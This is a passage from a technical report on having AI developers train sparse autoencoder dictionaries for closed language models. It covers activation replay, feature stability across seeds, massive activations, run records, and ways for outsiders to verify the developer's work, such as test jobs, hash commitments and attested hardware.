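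- one shared harvest: 476 + 48 × 12 = about 1,050 GPU-hours
- a new harvest for every trial: 48 × (476 + 12) = about 23,400 GPU-hours

Google's researchers trained dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models on stored activations. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. A developer could therefore easily afford to keep them through the ten days of the batched schedule. They add that training directly on activations as the model produces them could make more sense if researchers knew every setting in advance. They preferred to store activations so that they could vary sparsity separately and retrain whenever they liked.

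Parallel trials can overload the disks. To reduce the load, Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs draw from a shared server, which reads each batch from disk once and passes it to all of them. A job that falls behind can catch up later, so different dictionaries may receive the data in a different order. The researchers considered this tradeoff well worth making.

A developer could offer such a sweep as a single submission, much as NDIF accepts many runs in one session.

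### Replaying a smaller set of activations

A sweep takes even less compute if the developer collects fewer activations and uses each one several times. To measure how much activations can be reused, Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with text from FineWeb and an average of 32 active features. They trained one for every combination of four widths, three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens) and eight sizes of activation buffer. The largest buffer supplied a fresh activation for every training token, and the smallest held 1/128 as many, so training went through it 128 times.

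Replay trains the dictionary more on features in the buffer but can't add missing ones. If a feature occurs with probability p and the buffer holds U independent activations, the chance that the feature is missing is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, this is 37% with a million activations and about 0.005% with ten million. The formula is only a rough guide because activations from the same passage resemble each other.

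Very small buffers did badly. With 32,000 features and 128 million training tokens, explained variance was 0.587 with a buffer of one million activations and 0.661 when all activations were fresh. As the buffer grew, explained variance rose quickly and then levelled off. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance in the longest training runs.

| Features | Best explained variance | Sufficient buffer | Passes through the buffer |
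|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

The number of passes is also the factor by which replay reduces storage, and it ranged from 8 to 64 across the grid. For the narrowest dictionary in the longest runs, storage fell from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB. Doubling the width doubled the required buffer, so replay saves the least storage for wide dictionaries.

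Koriagin and colleagues summarise the results with an effective number of activations, which counts repeated ones at a discount. For a buffer of U activations and a training length of N tokens, it is

N_eff = U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))], where R = N/U − 1

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is worth almost as much as a fresh activation. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. Wider dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats: R* is 103.3 × D^(−0.526), where D is the width in thousands of features, so it falls from about 24 at the narrowest width to 8 at the widest. The formula for explained variance (EV), with N_eff in millions, is then

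EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

For a dictionary with 64,000 features trained on 1.28 billion tokens, using 80 million activations 16 times each gives an N_eff of about 750 million and a predicted score only 0.004 below that for fresh activations. Using 10 million activations 128 times each gives an N_eff of about 126 million and a predicted score 0.029 below that for fresh activations.

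The typical error of the fit was 0.005. When the researchers left out the middle training length and predicted it from the other two, the error was 0.003. Predicting the widest dictionary from the narrower ones worked for the longest training runs but less well for shorter ones. The required buffer size also depends on the text and the acceptable loss. In runs of 640 million tokens with 32,000 features, mathematical text needed a buffer of 80 million activations and Python code needed 40 million. Halving the acceptable loss doubled the required buffer for three of the four widths.

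Explained variance doesn't capture everything that replay might change, so the researchers ran *SAEBench* tests on 24 of the dictionaries. Sparse probing barely changed with buffer size, and automatic labelling worked well throughout. But feature absorption did not improve steadily as the buffer grew, and it got worse at widths of 32,000 and 64,000. Someone studying absorption should therefore test several buffer sizes instead of relying on explained variance. The researchers ran each setting in the main grid only once and did not measure how much running time replay saves.

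If the same pattern held for the example job, a buffer of 160 million activations would be a cautious choice for 65,536 features. It would take up about 2.3 TB instead of 43 TB, and harvesting it would take about 25 GPU-hours instead of 476. The sweep of 48 settings would then take about 600 GPU-hours, nearly all for training. But the largest models in these tests had about 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion, so a developer should check the buffer size with a few trial runs first.

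### Tuning on an open model first

Researchers can test settings on a small open model with little compute and without waiting in a queue. In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), for example, training each dictionary on 123 million tokens took about three hours on one GPU. Researchers could save several rounds with the developer if the settings they found this way also worked on the closed model.

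The best evidence on how much the arrangement slows tuning concerns the learning rate. McDougall and colleagues used the same rate for every dictionary in *Gemma Scope 2*, on models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One rate can therefore work across a hundredfold range of model sizes, though it may not have been the best for each. The team still trained dictionaries at several widths and L0 values for every model.

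*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested transfer more directly, on dictionaries for the part of a model that turns its final state into token scores. It chose a recipe on Qwen3.5-9B and then applied it to two smaller Qwen models and two Gemma models. Wider dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction on all of them, but this doesn't show that a separate search on each model would have chosen the same recipe. Koriagin and colleagues also found that the curve for replay kept its shape on other layers and on three Qwen models, but they had to refit its level each time.

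Sparsity penalties transfer badly between models. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the two largest models needed a much larger penalty than the others to reach a similar L0, because their activations were larger. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a controller that can remove this problem by measuring L0 during training and adjusting the penalty until L0 reaches a target. A researcher could then specify the L0 directly, as with TopK, but would still have to find out which L0 suits the closed model.

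Comparisons between dictionary types may not transfer from very small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries had an advantage on one test in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. They think this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. The evidence is weak, since the test is one of the two that Chanin considers unreliable, but it is still a reason to tune on the largest open model a researcher can afford.

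No published study appears to have tuned a dictionary on an open model and then checked the settings on a large closed one. A sensible researcher would use open models to fix mistakes, choose a learning rate and prevent dead features, and leave L0, width and layer for trials on the closed model. Those trials might take one or two batches (3.5 to 7 days in the illustrative schedule) instead of three.

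### Stopping bad runs early

The developer's software could also end unpromising runs without waiting for the researcher. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries at several points in a training run of 500 million tokens and found that many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. If all 48 trials ran for a tenth of their length and only the best 12 continued, training would take about 187 GPU-hours instead of 576.

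Reconstruction error is the safest signal for spotting a failed run and stopping it, because Chanin found that it changed smoothly during training while the other measures jumped around from one checkpoint to the next. It would be a poor way to choose between L0 values, though, since it can favour mixed features. Koriagin and colleagues' figures show that early results also understate the benefit of width, so the software should compare dictionaries only with others of the same width. Sparsity can also shift later in training. *D-Scope* used short trials to choose settings within a common sparsity range, but the results still varied after full training.

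Early stopping mainly saves computing time, because the researcher still waits for the rest of the batch. It saves days only if the specification also includes a fallback, such as restarting with half the learning rate if the error begins to climb. Without a fallback, the researcher might have to wait another 3.5-day round to retry a run that failed in its first hour.

### What batching cannot replace

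Batching suits studies whose settings researchers can list in advance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares five types of dictionary at six levels of sparsity on each of three models. A developer could train all 30 dictionaries for one model from a single submission.

Planning a sweep in advance helps much less when researchers change the question after looking at features. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model handles medical questions. The first dictionary, trained on web pages, has one broad feature for symptoms. The researcher trains the next one on conversations with patients and finds that the interesting features respond to how worried the patient sounds. This suggests trying a later layer and a different set of conversations. No sweep planned at the start would have included these choices, because each one depends on seeing the previous set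 of features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss the insights researchers gain from inspecting features by hand.

Replay would help, because changing the text takes less compute when there are fewer activations to collect. At Goodfire's speed, one eight-GPU machine would collect 160 million activations in a little over three hours. But the researcher would also need an interface for reading the features, and would still have to wait for each new job. Twelve rounds of this kind would take 42 days, however many GPUs the developer provided.

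McDougall and colleagues write that they are now more excited about using existing dictionaries for tasks such as debugging strange model behaviour than about inventing new types. A developer that wanted to support this work would help more by shortening the wait for small jobs than by allowing larger sweeps.

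## Can anyone reproduce a dictionary trained this way?

Reproducing a dictionary can mean any of three things:

- rerunning the same job, with the same activations, settings and seeds, to catch mistakes
- repeating the job with a new seed, to find out which features depend on chance
- confirming a scientific claim by another route, such as steering the model or finding the feature with a different type of dictionary

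Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the training job, change the seed or confirm a claim about a feature on an open model. On a closed model, only the developer can rerun the job or change the seed, although any researcher with the specification can ask it to. Confirming a claim also depends largely on the developer. Suppose a study reports that a feature makes a closed model cautious about medical questions. Outsiders can check through the ordinary interface whether the model is cautious, and look for a similar feature in an open model. But they can't show that this feature causes the caution unless the developer lets them change it.

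### How features vary with the seed

Even researchers who have the model's weights get different features from each run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

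Training produces features in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

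Under this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30%.

Many unmatched features look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only the first dictionary could easily have published the legal feature as a discovery about the model.

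Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same problem with 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token, and again only the starting weights differed. For each feature, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

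These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoders to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses another rule, in which two directions that point in exactly opposite ways can also match, so percentages of shared features are hard to interpret without knowing each study's matching rule.

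Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features come from groups of concepts that occupy a small region of the activation space. If several concepts lie in one plane, a dictionary can describe that plane with many sets of directions, and the seed determines which set it learns. They tested this on artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The dictionaries found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds covered much the same region, though few matched individually.

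Unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction. Switching them off reduced explained variance much less than switching off a quarter as many stable features. The seed may therefore not matter much for a study of the whole dictionary, but it matters a great deal for a claim about one feature.

Longer training reduced the problem, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A higher L0 made features less stable, with the share of stable features falling from 62% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 80. An L0 of around 200 worked best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probing tests, but a researcher who chooses it may get fewer features that recur. An older type of dictionary that uses a sparsity penalty had 81% stable features at an L0 of 62, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a k of 64.

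### Massive activations and the most important features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that in some models the most important features are the hardest to find again, though they ought to be the easiest. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten open models. Each dictionary had a k of 64 and four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by switching it off and recording how much the model's prediction error rose. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other dictionary.

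| Model | Features | Seeds | All features shared | 50 most important shared | 50 most important shared after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 5 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 5 | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14,336 | 5 | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16,384 | 5 | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 32,768 | 2 | 56% | 38% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 5 | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

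The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. They are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in these layers lies along a single direction, which statisticians call the first principal component (PC1). A dictionary could represent PC1 with one feature, but it can do equally well with several. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Two features can then have the directions

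d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

and together they reconstruct an activation of size a along PC1 exactly:

a v = (a / (2 cos θ)) (d₊ + d₋)

The parts along u cancel. This works for any u and any θ below 90 degrees, so each seed can lead to a different pair.

The same algebra explains why such features seem important, since switching off one alone does more damage than switching off both. When only one is off, the other's part along u no longer cancels, and the squared error is a² / (4 cos² θ). At an angle of 80 degrees this is about 8.3a², compared with a² when both are off.

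Delisle and Tan's correction subtracts PC1 from every activation before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the seven models where the most important features recurred less often than average, the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the proportion stayed between 44% and 68%, so the correction makes the top-ranked features reliable but does not remove the ordinary variation between seeds.

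A researcher can also correct an existing dictionary by leaving features that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking, which gave 77.5–96% sharing in nine of the models. An outsider can't reliably work out PC1 from the decoder alone, so the developer should also return that direction, in the decoder's coordinates. Another option is to add a small penalty on feature levels during TopK training. On GPT-2, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

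PC1 also distorts explained variance. The Qwen-2.5 dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The example specification in this report would not reliably prevent this, because dividing all activations by one constant doesn't change PC1's share of the variance, and leaving out start markers helps only with some models. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each passage, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1 8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5 7B. Outsiders can't tell which of these models a closed one resembles, so they should ask the developer to report PC1's share and the explained variance outside it.

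### Why a specification should ask for several seeds

A single returned dictionary is weak evidence that a feature exists. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, more than half of the features in one of the Pythia dictionaries were missing from the other. A good label doesn't prove that a feature exists either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some features' automatic labels still scored highly, but few of those features recurred across seeds.

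A researcher could ask for five dictionaries trained from different random seeds and trust only features that recur in at least two of the other four. If the runs are independent, a feature with a 5% chance of recurring in each dictionary would pass this test 1.4% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would almost always pass. A feature with a 50% chance would pass 69% of the time, so the researcher should report how many dictionaries each feature recurs in, as well as whether it passes.

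Training with extra seeds adds little compute because every run can use the same harvested activations. On the earlier estimates, one job takes 488 GPU-hours, and four more seeds would add 48. A developer that returned only scores could match the features across seeds itself and report how often each one recurred.

The developer could also combine the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Even modest pools produced dictionaries made up mostly of stable features.

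Training with several seeds reveals only differences due to chance, not errors that every run shares. If the developer matched activations to the wrong tokens when collecting them, every dictionary trained on that data would have the same fault. An L0 that is too low could also mix the same features in every run.

Too little training data can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. A dictionary trained on 5 million activations reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched. With 50 million activations, 29% matched. A developer that reuses a small set of activations to save compute should therefore compare a few of the resulting dictionaries,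 feature by feature, with one trained on a larger set.

### What happens when the developer retires the model

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models are not sufficient for research on internal mechanisms. One reason is that outsiders can't see the internals, which a dictionary service would partly remedy. Another is that developers change and withdraw their models, and the service would not prevent that.

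OpenAI will shut down o3 and GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. Going by the dates in their version names, these models will have lasted 16 to 20 months, less time than most doctoral projects take. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

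Researchers can't simply repeat the work on the replacement model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Scores differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model only three months apart. If a feature is missing from a dictionary for the new version, the original finding may have been wrong or the model may have changed, and an outsider can't tell which.

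Retiring a model ends ordinary access to it, but the developer may still have the weights. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A developer could make a similar arrangement for research, but it would have to keep suitable hardware and software for every old model.

Keeping the activations would be cheaper. The example job's buffer of 160 million activations takes up about 2.3 TB, and the developer could use it to train dictionaries with new seeds or settings years after retiring the model. Nobody could steer the retired model or measure loss recovered, and researchers could look up features only in the stored passages. But they could still check whether a feature recurs in a new dictionary, which is often the first thing a sceptical reader would want to know. The developer should agree in advance how long it will keep the buffer, because the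 service may also close, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service is doing.

### Missing details and changed software

A model can change without getting a new name. Michaelov and colleagues point out that numerical precision, hardware and software versions all affect results, and that developers of closed models rarely disclose them. If a developer updates its serving software between two rounds of collecting activations, the same text may produce slightly different activations. Computers also round numbers at each step, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences can grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Even an honest rerun may therefore produce different weights, so it makes more sense to compare the scores and matched features of two runs than to demand an exact match.

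Numerical precision occasionally makes a large difference. When Delisle and Tan switched off 50 features of a Qwen-2.5 dictionary at once, the values grew too large for the 16-bit number format they were using, so they had to repeat the experiment in another.

Details of the training matter too, and published studies define even basic terms such as "dead feature" differently. Gerasimov and colleagues' training program treats a feature as dead after more than 20 consecutive inactive batches. Delisle and Tan's analysis counts a feature as alive if it is active on roughly one token in a thousand. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* requires a minimum similarity between a living feature's encoder and decoder. The same dictionary could have a different share of dead features under each definition.

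Filtering and scaling can affect results more than the seed does. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes removing activations of extreme length when training dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, but does not give the cutoff. The omission probably matters little, because Delisle and Tan got much the same result with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Using no filter at all made a large difference. The unexplained share of variance outside PC1 was 92 to 220 times the reported overall share without a filter, and almost equal to it with one.

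An unreported seed has probably already affected a published finding. *Mechanistic Permutability* matched features between neighbouring layers using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose later learned in private correspondence with Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

### A minimum run record

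The developer's software could write most of the following record automatically. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

| Entry | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, checksum of the weights, numerical precision | Shows whether two jobs used the same model |
| Text | Dataset and revision, order and length of passages, any system prompt or chat formatting | Lets others run the same text through another model |
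| Filtering | Tokens and activations left out, the cutoff, the share removed | Lets the developer rebuild the same set of activations |
| Scaling | Mean, scaling constant, direction and share of PC1 | Lets researchers correct rankings and interpret explained variance |
| Training | Completed specification with every default, the rule for dead features, number format | Lets others change one setting and keep the rest |
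| Seeds | Seeds for starting weights and shuffling in each run | Allows a rerun, and shows which runs share a seed |
| Software | Versions of the serving, harvesting and training code, type of GPU | Helps to explain an unexpected difference |
| Evaluation | Test passages, formulas, raw prediction errors, matching rule | Makes scores comparable between studies |
| Storage | Checksums of the activations and dictionary, date on which the developer will delete the activations | Shows whether new seeds will be possible after the model's retirement |

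The record would supply almost all of the missing details. It would only partly solve the problem of changed software, because someone who knows which version was used may still be unable to run it. A developer that regards its serving software as secret could give a version label instead of a description, which would still show whether anything had changed. A record cannot make a retired model available again, and it cannot prove on its own that the developer ran the job it describes.

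Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist for authors to report whether the model they studied is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to test. The run record would identify the model. To ensure stability and availability, the developer would have to promise continued access, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does.

### Would a developer's records be better than academic ones?

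Dictionaries trained this way would plausibly be easier to reproduce than academic ones, because a developer would run every job through one program, which could fill in the default settings and save them each time. Academic teams often write new code for each project, which can introduce mistakes. Delisle and Tan disclose that their original code counted feature activity over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which made L0 about 6% too high until they corrected it. Academic teams can also publish a paper before they release the code and weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, list their learning rate, batch size and optimiser settings and use a public dataset, but at publication they had only promised the code and weights.

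So far, developers' own dictionaries don't support this argument. A comparison in *Llama Scope* (2024) lists the training data as proprietary for the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and the ratio of features to activation length as proprietary for Claude and GPT-4. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* describes the text only as in-house data and gives no learning rate, token count or seed, even though it uses a single pipeline for all seven models, which should make documentation easy.

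By contrast, Delisle and Tan's appendix gives the seeds, dataset, passage length, number formats, optimiser settings and matching rule, and they published their code and dictionaries. Readers could learn of the counting error only because Delisle and Tan documented their work so closely. A single pipeline makes good records easier to keep, but someone still has to decide to publish them.

A submitted job would have an advantage over the dictionaries that developers train for themselves, because the researcher writes the specification and can publish it. The width, learning rate, seeds and choice of public text would then all be known. The record could still omit details that only the developer has, such as the precision, the serving software and any default filter. If the developer also published its training program, other teams could run the completed specification on an open model, and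 any setting they had to guess should have been in the record.

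## How can an outsider check that the run was done as specified?

The developer writes the run record, so it is little help to a researcher who doubts the developer. The dictionary is also weak evidence, because one trained on the wrong layer, or on a tenth of the requested text, would still look normal. Outside evaluators face the same problem with developers' safety tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists confirming the soundness of developers' own evaluations as a core function of third-party assessment.

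### What could go wrong

- **An honest bug.** The software reads the wrong layer, attaches activations to the wrong tokens or forgets the scaling constant.
- **A different model version.** The developer uses an older version, a more heavily rounded copy that needs less computing, or a version from before the latest safety training.
- **Altered data.** The developer filters out some passages or stops the harvest early. Harvesting a tenth of the text in the example job would save about 428 GPU-hours, and explained variance might barely change.
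- **Selective reporting.** The developer trains several dictionaries and returns the one with the least embarrassing features.

Customers of ordinary AI services have similar worries. Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that a company could serve a smaller model than it advertises, or skip part of a customer's data during fine-tuning, and the customer would see only the result.

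| Failure | Cheapest check likely to reveal it | Check that works against deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | Same pipeline on an open model, or a test job with a known answer | Observer who reads the code |
| Different model version | Observer who compares checksums | Attested hardware for both the job and the public service |
| Altered data | Test job with planted phrases | Attested hardware or proof of training |
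| Selective reporting | Repeat jobs under other names | Seeds fixed in advance and a public log of every job |

### Open models and test jobs

The easiest check is to run the developer's pipeline on an open model and compare the results with an outsider's. The developer trains a dictionary for a model such as Llama-3.1 8B from a published specification, and anyone with a suitable GPU does the same. If both use the same seeds, their dictionaries should share far more features than the 42% shared by Pythia-160M dictionaries trained with different seeds. If they don't, one of the programs probably has a bug.

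Running the developer's code on a small model would leave much of it untested, because the hardest parts of harvesting activations arise when a model is split across several GPUs. Kimi K2 Thinking would be a more demanding test, though fewer outsiders could run it. Neither test would show how the developer handles its own model.

For that, researchers can submit jobs to which they already know the answer. Three would be useful:

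- **Artificial activations.** The researcher builds activations from 50 known directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, and asks the developer to train on them instead of a harvest. The dictionary should contain those directions. This tests the training program but not the harvest.
- **A hook point before the first layer.** In most current models, the vector there depends only on the token. If a word appears ten times in a text, every feature must have the same level all ten times. If the levels differ, the software is probably attaching activations to the wrong tokens.
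- **Planted phrases.** The researcher adds invented phrases to the training text, and the dictionary should learn features for them. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary of 65,536 features needs a concept to appear about once in 65,000 tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, each phrase should therefore appear in at least one passage in 64.

If most of the planted phrases have no feature, the developer may have dropped or replaced some of the text. This test needs its own harvest, but 160 million tokens would probably be enough. It also looks more like an ordinary job than the other two tests do, which matters because a developer that recognised a test could run it properly and cut corners elsewhere.

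### A random sample of activations

Researchers can recompute L0 and explained variance themselves if they have the dictionary and some activations. A thousand activations from the example job would take up only 14 MB, and the developer could supply them in the same rotated coordinates as the dictionary.

The developer must not know in advance which activations the researcher will choose, or it could adjust the dictionary to suit them. It should therefore first publish a short code that commits it to the whole set. One way to do this is with a Merkle tree. The developer computes a hash of each activation, similar to a checksum, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until only one remains, which is the code it publishes. Later it can release any activation along with about 32 intermediate hashes, and the researcher can confirm that it was among the original 3 billion.

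A sample would reveal a false score, a missing scaling constant or a dictionary from another job, but not which model produced the activations.

It could also reveal that the developer had harvested less text than it reported. Suppose the developer reports 3 billion different activations but really harvested 10 million and used each 300 times. A random sample of 10,000 from the full training sequence would contain about five identical pairs:

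10,000² / (2 × 10,000,000) = 5

If all 3 billion were different, the expected number would be about 0.02. The developer could release only hashes of the activations for this test, since identical activations have identical hashes. The researcher should leave out the first few tokens of each passage, because passages that open with the same words produce the same activations there. A dishonest developer could defeat the test by adding a little noise to each copy.

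### Repeat jobs under other names

Two researchers at different institutions could submit the same specification, with the same seeds, without telling the developer they are working together. Their dictionaries should be nearly identical. A large difference could mean the model had changed between the jobs, or the developer had treated one customer differently.

If the developer altered one job in ten at random, a pair of repeated jobs would have an 18% chance of containing exactly one altered job. Ten pairs would have an 86% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. Repeating jobs from stored activations takes little computing but would miss any fault in how those activations were collected. No number of repeats would reveal a fault that affects every job.

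The developer's terms may forbid accounts under false names, so the agreement should allow a certain number of undisclosed repeats each year. The specification should also fix the seeds, because otherwise the developer can train ten dictionaries, each a genuine result, and return whichever it prefers.

### An observer on site

An observer could check the run directly by comparing the checksum of the weights used for the dictionary with that of the weights on the public servers, reading the harvesting code, and watching the developer rerun part of a job. Comparing checksums takes little computing and would reveal whether the developer used a different model version. None of the easier checks can reliably detect this.

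Developers tend to worry that an observer might leave with confidential information. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use routinely, such as on-site review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. They also recommend appointing one staff member to coordinate each visit, because companies may have few people with the time or experience to supervise outsiders. An observer could not attend every job, but could choose a few finished ones at random to check.

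### Attested hardware

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change it. The hardware then issues a signed report of what software is running inside, a process called remote attestation.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended this to the training, fine-tuning and use of language models, with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their method would need only small changes for a dictionary job:

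1. The Intel hardware computes a hash of the software before it starts, including the harvesting and training programs.
2. The GPU supplies its own signed report, and the processor and GPU set up an encrypted connection.
3. The researcher submits the specification with a random number, so that the developer cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The program hashes the model's weights, the text and the specification as it loads them. It then runs the job and hashes the finished dictionary.
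5. The Intel hardware signs a report that contains all these hashes and the random number.
6. The researcher checks the signature and the software against reference values, and compares the other hashes with those of the specification, text and dictionary.

The text causes a difficulty. It may be too large for the protected memory, so the program reads passages in random order from a disk that the developer controls. An ordinary hash of the passages would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply one number per passage:

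H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(d_n, n)

The function h turns passage d_i and its position i into a large number, and the multiplication uses a finite number system so that H stays a fixed length. H is the same whatever the order of multiplication, but it changes if anyone drops, alters or swaps a passage.

In their tests, these measurements lengthened fine-tuning by at most 2.27%. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per passage, so hashing the 2.9 million passages in the example job would take about two hours of processor time. If the trainer reads activations back from an unprotected disk, the program should hash them in large blocks, because hashing 3 billion of them one by one at the same speed would take 83 days of processor time.

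The TEE also slows the work. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same tasks on one machine with protection on and off. With eight GPUs, protection slowed serving a model of 229 billion parameters by about 3%. It slowed training by 10–13%, and by 24% in one run that used 8-bit numbers. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between chips, and computation on each GPU was unaffected.

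A harvest would probably slow down more than ordinary serving, because most of the serving delay occurs while the model processes its input, and a harvest only processes input. The overhead was about 1% when the model processed 1,024 input tokens and generated 2,048, but 14% when it generated only 256. Even a 25% overhead would add only about 119 GPU-hours to the example harvest. Training a dictionary on one GPU would avoid the traffic between GPUs that slowed training in these tests.

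Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the protected machine. No published system appears to have attested a dictionary job. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. A harvest should be easier to divide than ordinary training, because each machine can process its own passages and the machines' H values can then be multiplied together.

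A valid report shows that a particular program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular dictionary, but not that the program was correct, because a program with a bug produces an equally valid report. The researcher also has to know which program the hash belongs to. This is easy if the program is published, as a training program can be, but if the serving software is secret, an auditor would have to inspect it and confirm its hash.

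*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence also depends on the implementation, on up-to-date reference values and on the manufacturer's own systems. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, but these are a greater concern here because the developer may keep the machines in its own building. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel machines that counted as fully trusted. They used these keys to run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's check. The risk is smaller if a separate cloud company controls the building, since the two companies would have to cooperate in the deception.

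*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for older GPUs that lack this protection. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy computing, and a small trusted processor recomputes randomly chosen parts. If 1% of the batches in a dictionary job were wrong, rechecking 500 randomly chosen batches would have a 99.3% chance of revealing at least one error.

### Cryptographic proof of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. The developer produces a mathematical certificate that a stated calculation gave a stated result, and anyone can check the certificate without learning the weights.

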